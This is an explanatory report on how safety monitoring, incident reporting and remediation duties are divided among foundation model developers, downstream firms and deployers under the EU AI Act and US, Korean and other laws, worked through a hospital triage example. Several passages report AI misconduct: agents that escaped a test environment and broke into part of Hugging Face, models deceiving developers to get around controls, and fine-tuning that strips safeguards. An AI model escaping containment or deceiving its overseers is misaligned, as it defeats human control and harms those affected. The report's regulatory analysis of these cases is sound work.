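# Dividing safety duties between foundation model developers and downstream deployers

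## Who trains, adapts and uses a model, and which duties are in dispute

A foundation model is an AI model that an organisation trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. European Union law calls it a general-purpose AI model. Training one takes skilled engineers, large amounts of data and computing power that few companies can afford. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, conservatively estimate that a model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, costs around $100 million. So most organisations that want such a model adapt one that somebody else trained or buy a product that contains one. If the product then harms someone, several organisations will have helped make it. Lawmakers, companies and scholars disagree about which of them should watch for harm, which should report it and which should correct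 the fault.

### The roles

The developer is the organisation that trains a foundation model and releases it or sells access to it. A modifier changes another organisation's model, most often by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of specialised examples. An application provider builds a model into a product and supplies that product under its own name. A deployer, such as a hospital or an employer, uses the product in its own work. Modifiers, application providers and deployers are all downstream parties. The product also affects people who had no part in making or choosing it, such as patients and job applicants. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls such a person the recipient.

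Writers disagree on vocabulary. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model for a particular use, and they would call a hospital that uses the adapted model a "user". Under the EU's AI Act, the hospital is the deployer.

One firm can also fill several roles at once. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, give the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, supplies models to other firms and runs its own chatbot. Starting from 36 large model providers, they searched public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and found relationships among about 9,700 organisations. These relationships form a network more than a chain, with loops, because data from users can flow back upstream to improve the model. Public documents leave out private deals, so the map is incomplete, and an outsider may have no way to tell whose model a given hospital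 product uses.

Fine-tuning makes it harder to distinguish developers from modifiers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes it as joint production, in which the developer supplies the base model and computing power, and the downstream firm supplies data and expertise in its field. Hacker and colleagues would treat a firm as a developer only if its fine-tuning significantly changes the risks, for instance by removing safety layers or using a biased dataset. Routine fine-tuning would not count, but every firm that fine-tunes would have to test whether it had increased the risks. A firm that leaves the model unchanged but writes instructions for it or gives it documents to draw on is an application provider, not a modifier, even though this can change the product's behaviour a good deal.

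Some suppliers fit none of these roles. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, often depend on tools that outside firms build and maintain. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that these firms fall outside the AI Act's main categories.

### How a model reaches other firms

A developer can offer its model through its own interface, let a cloud company host it, or publish the weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). This choice largely determines what the developer can later see and change.

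When customers use a model through the developer's own interface, the model runs on machines the developer operates. The customer's software sends it text (the prompt) and receives an answer. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the developer can update safety filters, monitor how customers use the model, revoke access or shut the system down. How much the developer can monitor depends on which records it keeps. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts and responses. Approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs, an arrangement known as zero data retention. OpenAI then holds those customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies and for any moderation and reporting the law requires. A developer's terms may therefore already shift part of the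 monitoring to its customers.

Developers keep these logs mainly to catch misuse. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for business customers who had previously had no retention, because some attacks become visible only across many requests, as it explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. These logs can show a hacker trying hundreds of variations on a prompt, but not whether a medical answer was right or what happened to the patient.

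A cloud host adds another company between the developer and the deployer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, for up to 30 days and may have staff review them. Anthropic requires this review as a condition of access but receives none of the content. Microsoft has a similar arrangement for the OpenAI models it hosts. OpenAI has no access to prompts, outputs or fine-tuning data, and Microsoft's employees review what its abuse monitoring flags. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS can also ask a customer to explain its use and can suspend access if the customer breaks the terms or does not reply.

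These duties depend on which company runs the model, which may not be the company that bills the customer. Customers can also buy Claude through Microsoft, but according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic operates that service even when it runs on Microsoft's infrastructure, and reviews the content that its safety systems flag. Amazon's customers can choose either arrangement. Data that Anthropic requires them to retain stays with AWS if they use Bedrock, but Anthropic handles it if they use a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS.

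A developer may keep some control over a hosted model even if it reads none of the requests or answers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the company's retention rules to its strongest models on every cloud platform that offers them, and keeps its usage policy and real-time safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) in force for customers with zero retention. The OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates, so OpenAI would presumably have to make any correction through Microsoft.

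A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of its control, because anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, acknowledged that after release the company could neither add protections nor revoke access if attackers altered the models to do harm. It also warned that some businesses would have to build extra safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted products. A theft or leak has much the same effect. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that a developer whose weights have leaked cannot shut down the systems that others build with them. The developer can still publish a warning or a better version, but it cannot make anyone act on either, and it often has no list of users to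 notify.

An open-weight model can still be supervised if a firm runs it on a cloud host. Amazon offers OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models alongside its closed ones, and can suspend a customer's access to them. It retains flagged traffic on the closed models for 30 days but exempts the gpt-oss models from this retention.

### The three duties

Monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence of how a model or product behaves in use. Incident reporting means telling an authority, or another party in the chain, about harm or a serious malfunction. Remediation means correcting a fault or limiting its harm through a patch, a warning, a restriction, a rollback to an earlier version or withdrawal from use. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible responses to harm into halting it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing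 it. Remediation covers the first two. Compensation falls under liability law, though the prospect of paying it may affect how hard a firm works at its other duties.

Monitoring, incident reporting and remediation all require knowledge, access and authority. To monitor a medical product, someone must be able to read its outputs, know enough medicine to recognise a bad one, and have permission to look at patients' data. To report an incident, someone must learn that a patient was harmed, have reason to suspect the software, hold relevant records, and be free to share them, which a confidentiality clause may prevent. Remediation is more demanding still, because someone must work out which component failed, be able to change it, and have the right to alter or withdraw a product that other people depend on.

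The legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, whom Reed and colleagues cite, argue that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has both knowledge and control. AI supply chains tend to divide these between different parties. Developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how others will use the models. The firms that adapt models for the settings where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically capable. Users understand their own work best but may never hear of a weakness that the developer found years earlier.

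Better disclosure would remove some of this ignorance, since firms often withhold what they know about risks for commercial reasons. But some would remain, because a supplier may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when two firms' components interact.

### One patient, three firms

Suppose a developer sells access to a foundation model through its own interface, with ordinary logging. A medical software firm fine-tunes the model on past emergency cases and sells it as a triage assistant, which uses a nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs to suggest how urgently the patient needs a doctor. The firm is thus both modifier and application provider. A hospital installs the assistant. When a patient arrives with a serious blood infection, the assistant ranks the patient as able to wait, and the staff follow the ranking. Four hours later the patient is in intensive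 care.

Several faults could have produced that ranking, and nobody knows that evening which one did. The base model may handle certain phrasings badly, or the fine-tuning data may have contained too few patients like this one. The software firm's program may have cut off the end of the nurse's notes before sending them to the model, or the notes may have left out the one reading that mattered.

| Firm | What it knows | What it does not know | What it can do |
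|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the base model, and which weaknesses it found; the text of the request and the answer, for as long as it keeps the logs | That a patient came to harm; how the hospital uses the rankings | Adjust filters, release a corrected base model, warn its customers, cut off the software firm |
| Medical software firm | Its fine-tuning data, instructions and test results; which hospitals run the assistant | Much of how the developer trained the base model; the patient's outcome, unless the hospital passes it on | Retrain the model, change the instructions, return to an earlier version, warn every hospital, switch the assistant off |
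| Hospital | The patient's condition and outcome; the ranking; what the staff did with it | Why the assistant ranked the patient low; whether other hospitals have had similar cases | Treat the patient, overrule the assistant or stop using it, tell the software firm and the authorities |

The hospital can protect its own patients within minutes but can't protect patients at other hospitals. The software firm has the widest choice of remedies but no reason to use them until someone reports the problem. The developer could stop the assistant everywhere at once by cutting off the software firm, but this would also take it away from hospitals where it works well. The developer has little reason to consider doing so, because its logs contain no sign that this answer was wrong.

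A different route to the model would change these entries. If the software firm had zero data retention, which is plausible for a company that handles health records, the developer would probably have no copy of the exchange. If the firm used a host like Bedrock, any records would be held by the host, which didn't train the model and knows nothing about the ward. With open weights, the developer might not know that the software firm exists. The firm could then change any part of the model, but would have to find the fault without the developer's records of how the base model was trained.

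Faults are harder to trace when more suppliers are involved. Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model that warns of sepsis relies on patient records written partly with another company's voice-to-text product, which transcribes doctors' dictation. An update improves the product's overall performance but makes it worse at transcribing a few medical terms spoken in certain accents. The sepsis model starts to misjudge patients in some hospitals, doctors respond more slowly to urgent cases, and several hospitals let their contracts lapse. The sepsis firm may not know that the voice-to-text supplier exists, and the supplier may not know that its update caused harm. Updates to ordinary software can also cause harm downstream, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stranded millions of travellers in July 2024.

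There are four main positions on who should carry the duties in cases like these. One would place most of them on developers, who have the most expertise and money and whose corrections can reach every product that uses the model. A second would place them on the firms that adapt and use models, because those firms choose the use and know the setting in which harm occurs. A third would divide the duties by what each party controls. Reed and colleagues argue for a version that also weighs each party's contribution, knowledge and capacity to prevent harm, while leaving the regulated user answerable first. The fourth would make one company answer for the whole product. Drug law does this with the marketing authorisation holder, the company legally responsible for a medicine on the market and for monitoring, reporting and correcting harms after it goes on sale (pharmacovigilance).

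## What present law asks of each party

The European Union's AI Act divides these duties in more detail than any other current law. It combines several of the four positions. Developers owe some duties for their models, the company that sells a finished product is responsible for it, and the organisations that use it have lighter duties. California, New York and Illinois regulate only the largest developers.

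The Act calls both developers and application providers "providers", which can mislead. Developers provide models, while application providers provide systems, meaning working products such as the triage assistant. The strictest rules apply to systems, so a company that supplies only the model inside a dangerous product may have much lighter duties than the company that sells the product.

### Developers' duties for their models

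Article 53 has applied since August 2025 to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, and it mostly concerns documents. The developer must write technical documentation that the authorities can request. It must also give firms that plan to build the model into a product the information they need to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists the minimum contents of this information, which include acceptable uses, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means of integration and the origin of the training data.

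That list does not include test results or known failures. A developer that knows its model misreads nurses' abbreviations might have to disclose this as a limitation, but the Act is unclear on this point and protects trade secrets. A developer that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to supply the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk.

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean dangers that come with the most capable general-purpose models and could spread across the EU market. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). Article 55 requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce the risks and secure the models against theft. Developers must also "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible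 corrective measures (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
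- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in this definition vague or undefined, which has drawn complaints from companies trying to build reporting procedures around it.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that OpenAI and other developers have signed, sets incident reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, counted from when they become aware that their model was involved. They then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60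 days of the resolution.

Signatories also promise to look for incidents in sources such as news coverage and incident databases, and to tell downstream firms and users how to report incidents to them. This is the closest EU rules come to requiring a developer to monitor what its model does inside other companies' products. The Code does not require a software firm or a hospital to report incidents to the developer.

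The best-known reports under these rules so far concern developers' own experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but might not cover the next one. One reason, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, is that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI attributed the breach chiefly to a research model it had never released. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, also conclude from the case that the law should have stronger information-sharing requirements.

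The wiki case exposed a different weakness, which is that no deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without consequences. OpenAI reported the case, but as TNW points out, nobody has explained under which obligation, since the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm. The same problem would arise if a triage assistant ranked a patient wrongly but a nurse caught the mistake.

In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

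### Duties for high-risk products

For products, nearly all duties depend on whether the Act classes the system as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval under EU safety law, or because it is such a product itself, as many medical devices are. It can also be high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The high-risk duties do not apply to a company that sells an ordinary drafting assistant, or to its customers.

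Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after sale, following a written plan. The provider must actively collect and analyse data, from deployers or other sources, on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, even if no one has been hurt, and must inform the deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also notify the authorities and investigate the causes with any deployer that reported the problem.

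Article 73 requires the provider to report incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The final deadlines largely match those in the Code of Practice.

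| Event | Developer of a systemic-risk model, under the Code | Provider of a high-risk system, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate limit |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |
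| Who receives the report | AI Office | National market surveillance authority |

Under Article 73, the reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. On one reading, a hospital that waits two weeks before telling its software provider leaves the provider one day to report. The provider can, however, submit an incomplete report first and complete it later.

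After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

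Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign human oversight to competent people, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to believe that the system endangers people even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. A deployer that cannot reach the provider takes over the provider's reporting duty under Article 73.

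A deployer's monitoring thus depends on the provider's instructions. If these mention only uptime and error messages, a hospital could follow them and never compare the assistant's rankings with what happened to the patients.

### When a downstream firm becomes a provider

The medical software firm in the triage example is a provider from the start, because it develops a system and sells it under its own name. Article 25 lists three ways other downstream parties can become providers of somebody else's system. A firm can put its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may then allocate the duties differently. It can substantially modify a high-risk system. Or it can change the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk, as a hospital would if it set up a general chatbot to rank emergency patients.

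A substantial modification is a change made after the product goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A provider can therefore plan for some updates in advance, including those of a system that continues to learn, without needing a new assessment for each one.

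This definition fits a machine rebuilt in a workshop better than software that runs on a hosted model. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, stresses that AI systems change frequently. Suppose the developer replaces the model behind the triage assistant with a newer version, and the assistant begins to rank patients differently. The software firm has changed nothing, but it remains the provider and presumably has to work out whether its product still complies. The Act does not make clear whether the developer's update counts as a modification or, if it does, whether the developer or the firm is treated as having made it.

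When a downstream party becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that status but must cooperate with the new provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the original provider to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do this.

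The duty to describe known failure modes goes further than the minimum list under Article 53, but it benefits a firm that converts someone else's finished system. The triage firm instead bought access to a model, so it would have to rely on the general documentation and on whatever its written agreement with the developer provides under Article 25(4).

A modifier can also become the provider of a *model*, whether or not it provides a system. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original model. A modifier that uses more than that takes on a developer's duties, though its documentation need cover only its own changes. If the modifier cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other.

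Few firms that fine-tune a model will come near this threshold. Training computation is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens (word fragments) it processes. Fine-tuning leaves the size unchanged, so to reach the threshold a firm would have to train on about a third as many tokens as the developer did, or 5 trillion for a model trained on 15 trillion. A million past emergency cases of 500 tokens each come to 500 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of that amount.

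A computing threshold is easy to apply, and it spares thousands of small firms from a developer's obligations. But it is a poor measure of danger, because a modifier can remove a model's safety training with very little computation. Hacker and colleagues' test, which depends on the change in risk, would cover that case. The Act covers it only if the modified model is used in a high-risk system, and then through the rules for systems.

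### Later dates, a second supervisor and unfinished guidance

Most of the high-risk duties have not started. They were due in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late, as were the national authorities. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing safety law. The law firm Cooley notes that the regulation left the rules for general-purpose models on their original schedule, and that the AI Office gained its powers to enforce them in August 2026. Developers' duties are therefore enforceable more than a year before those of application providers and deployers.

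The postponement covers the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and sets out the duties in Articles 20, 25 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but they cover no systems until the definition of high-risk systems is in force.

The Act will apply to products already on sale at the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Developers often retire old models within a year or two, so an application provider may find it hard to keep its design unchanged for long.

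The amendments also gave the AI Office sole competence over a system if the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. As exceptions, national authorities still supervise medical devices and other products under existing safety law, critical infrastructure, and certain systems for police, border control, courts and banks. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that providers under the AI Office's supervision will send their serious-incident reports to the Office.

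If a developer builds a hiring tool on its own model and sells it to employers, the developer would report a serious incident to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the authority in the country where the developer or its representative is based. An employer that uses the tool stays under national supervision and would inform its own national authority. If an independent software firm built the tool on the same model, the firm would report to national authorities, and the AI Office would supervise only the model.

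Companies still lack much of the official guidance on how to apply these rules. The Act required guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. The European Commission published a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and closed the consultation in November, but no final version seems to have followed. The draft separates the duties of different operators and explains how they fit with reporting under other EU laws.

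Guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification were still in preparation in June 2026, according to CERRE. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) covers only which systems are high-risk and leaves the obligations of providers and deployers to later documents. Guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, is due by September 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists one published technical standard, on quality management. The rest were still in development.

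### The triage patient under EU law

The triage assistant is high-risk on two grounds. Annex III lists emergency patient triage, and software that informs treatment decisions is generally also a medical device. The high-risk duties apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Suppose that the patient with the blood infection arrives after that date and the assistant is new enough for the Act to cover it.

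Medical-device law then changes what the software firm has to report. When an AI system is a medical device, Article 73(10) of the AI Act limits what its provider must report under the Act to breaches of fundamental-rights law, such as discrimination between groups of patients. The firm reports injuries under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which treats it as the manufacturer. That regulation generally allows 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in a patient's health. A transfer to intensive care after four hours of waiting probably falls under the 10-day limit.

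| Who | What triggers the duty | Whom it must tell | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | It identifies a serious incident | The software firm first, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority | Immediately |
| Software firm, as device manufacturer | It learns of the patient's deterioration and suspects a link to the assistant | The national authority for medical devices | At once, and within 10 days of learning of the incident |
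| Software firm, as AI Act provider | It finds a likely breach of fundamental-rights law | The national authority chosen for this purpose | Within 15 days, or 2 if widespread |
| Developer of a systemic-risk model that has signed the Code | It learns that its model was involved in serious harm to health | The AI Office | Within 15 days, or 10 if the patient dies |
| Developer of any other model | None | Nobody | No deadline |

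If the patient arrived today, the AI Act duties of the hospital and of the software firm as provider would not yet apply. The firm would still have to report as a device manufacturer, and a developer of a systemic-risk model would still have to report to the AI Office.

Neither the hospital nor the software firm has a statutory duty to tell the developer about the incident. The hospital informs the software firm and the authority, and the software firm informs an authority. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of serious incidents reported to them under the AI Act. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the developer could learn of the incident through it. But the Act does not require anyone to pass the information on, so a developer could fully meet its own reporting duty without ever hearing of the patient.

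The software firm has most of the legal duty to correct faults. It must find the cause, fix or withdraw the assistant, and inform the other hospitals. The hospital must suspend the assistant if it has reason to think that normal use is dangerous. The developer of a systemic-risk model must include possible corrective measures in any incident report and keep reducing systemic risks, but one bad ranking in one hospital hardly counts as one. No provision clearly requires the developer to repair a fault in the base model when a product built on it harms someone.

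### No duty on suppliers to help an investigation

Article 73 requires the provider of the high-risk system to investigate and to cooperate with the authorities, but it places no such duty on the companies that supplied its components. The software firm may have 10 or 15 days to explain a ranking from a model it did not train and cannot inspect, and it may no longer be able to query the version that produced the ranking.

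The ban on tampering with evidence has the same limit. The software firm must tell the authorities before it alters the assistant in ways that could spoil the inquiry. But Article 73 does not stop the developer from making a scheduled update to the hosted model the next morning, unaware of the patient. It also does not require the developer to preserve its logs. If the developer deletes them after 30 days and the investigation starts slowly, the best record of the exchange may already be gone.

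Several other rules partly fill this gap. The parties' written agreement must now specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, and regulators can fine companies that breach this requirement. The agreement should cover help with investigating serious incidents, since that is one of the provider's obligations, but the Act sets no deadline or minimum level of help. Signatories of the Code of Practice also promise to answer downstream firms' requests for information those firms need to meet their obligations, normally within 14 days. An answer that takes 14 days would come too late for a report due within 10 days, but it could still help the investigation that follows.

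The authorities have more power than the software firm. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75. The AI Office can compel the developer to provide access and must pass on relevant information within 30 days. The authority must first have made all appropriate efforts to get the information itself, and it is investigating whether the Act was breached, which is a narrower question than why the patient had to wait. For systems under its sole supervision, the AI Office can also order a company to retain data. In those cases the same company made both the model and the system, so an uncooperative supplier is hardly a problem.

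The gap is therefore smaller than it appears from the text of Article 73 alone, especially since the 2026 amendments. A software firm should get some help if it has a careful contract and its developer has signed the Code. A firm that accepted standard terms, or downloaded a model whose developer does not know who uses it, might get none.

### American state laws

The United States has no comparable federal statute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. Covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents.

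A developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They also include injuries resulting from the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

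The triage patient's case meets none of these tests. SB 53 would not require the developer to report it, and the law places no duties on the software firm or the hospital. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a comparison of SB 53 and the AI Act by Gomez and colleagues. They found that the two laws differ even in the kinds of harm they cover, and that neither has a mechanism for adding up related incidents that are individually too small to report. If fifty hospitals each had one wrongly ranked patient, nobody would have to report the pattern.

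New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but requires faster incident reporting. Large developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028. These audits may show whether a developer follows its own incident procedures, but the developer will not learn from them what happened in a hospital that uses its model.

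In 2024, Colorado chose an approach closer to the EU's. Its AI Act, SB 24-205, gave developers and deployers separate duties to address discrimination by AI systems that influence important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and health care. Developers had to give deployers documentation on a system's limitations, evaluation and known harmful uses. If a developer discovered that its system had probably caused discrimination, or received a credible report of this from a deployer, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and all known deployers. Deployers had to assess the system's impact every year and report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general, also within 90 days.

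Under Colorado's 2024 law, a complaint from one deployer could lead to a warning to all the others. The laws on frontier developers do not provide for this. Colorado lawmakers postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, then reopened its substance in the 2026 session, so the 2024 text is better evidence of how a state might divide the duties than of what Colorado companies must do now.

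### Korea and other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, regulates both large models and sensitive uses. Companies whose systems took more than 10²⁶ operations to train must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, maintain arrangements to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, in health care for example, must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records. Unlike Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the law sets no deadlines for reporting each incident. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

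Schwab and colleagues looked for rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and serious incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. Their data run to the end of July 2026. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Almost none placed a binding duty on the company that builds the model, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required a developer to evaluate a model.

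Where reporting duties existed, governments had mostly borrowed them from older regulatory regimes. The duties fell on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms such as banks, whose regulators already had channels for reports. A regulator that knows the sector can act on a report without waiting for a new AI agency. But in most of these countries, a hospital or bank may have to report harm from an AI product to a regulator with no authority over the developer. In every case, that developer is either based abroad or does not build frontier models.

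## The case for placing the main duties on developers

Supporters of this position start from the number of companies involved. A regulator with a few dozen engineers could closely examine the few firms that build the most advanced models, but not the thousands of firms downstream. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, five to ten firms in the United States build such models, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, report that Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify them, grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year.

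Developers also have more money and expertise than most of their customers, and they know how they trained the model. Some faults arise in training and are hard to see from outside. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, for example, that if a model learned to deceive its users, they would have little ability to detect it. The medical software firm in the triage example can't inspect the base model for ordinary faults either.

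If the developer hosts the model, one correction can reach every product built on it. Suppose the model misreads a common abbreviation for low blood pressure. A software firm using the model could work around the error in its own instructions, but a pharmacy's chatbot and an insurer's claims tool built on the same model would keep making it until each company noticed.

American lawmakers have largely accepted this reasoning for the gravest risks, as in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In November 2026, three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act that would require safety frameworks and incident reports from the leading labs. One of them, Celeste Maloy, said that these companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety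 Legislation*, 2026).

### How a modified model can become more dangerous

Rules on developers may fail if another firm can undo the developers' work. Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, assume that the EU and UK will regulate developers, and ask how lawmakers should treat firms that modify models. This group includes firms that fine-tune a model or build software around it to extend its abilities (scaffolding), but not firms that use a model as it is.

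Experiments show that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards cheaply, covertly or even by accident. Modifications can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which Davidson and others estimated how much extra training computation would match the gains from techniques that improve a finished model. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in computation, and many were worth more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer may therefore have tested the safety of a less capable model than the one its customer ends up with.

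Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model caused harm, perhaps because causation is hard to prove. For example, modified image generators have made deepfakes more realistic, but the researchers don't know whether the harmful deepfakes in news reports came from modified models. Their case for new rules therefore depends mainly on what experiments have shown to be possible.

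### Three options for lawmakers

Lawmakers could regulate modifiers directly, so that a regulator could act against a firm that had made a model more dangerous without waiting for the developer to do so. Even with a light duty, such as registration, the regulator would know who is modifying which models. But start-ups would find compliance harder than large companies, and some might leave the market or ignore the rules. There may also be too few experts to write and review good safety assessments for so many firms. A modifier with limited access to the model may be unable to find or fix the danger.

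Alternatively, lawmakers could make developers responsible for reducing the risks of modification. Developers might have to vet customers, watch for prohibited fine-tuning, and leave a safety margin for likely modifications when they judge whether a model is safe. Many developers say they already do some of this. Williams and colleagues compare this approach to an EU regulation on chemicals that can be made into explosives, under which suppliers must check that buyers have a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. But the regulator might have no power over a modifier that got around the developer's controls. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent company to do.

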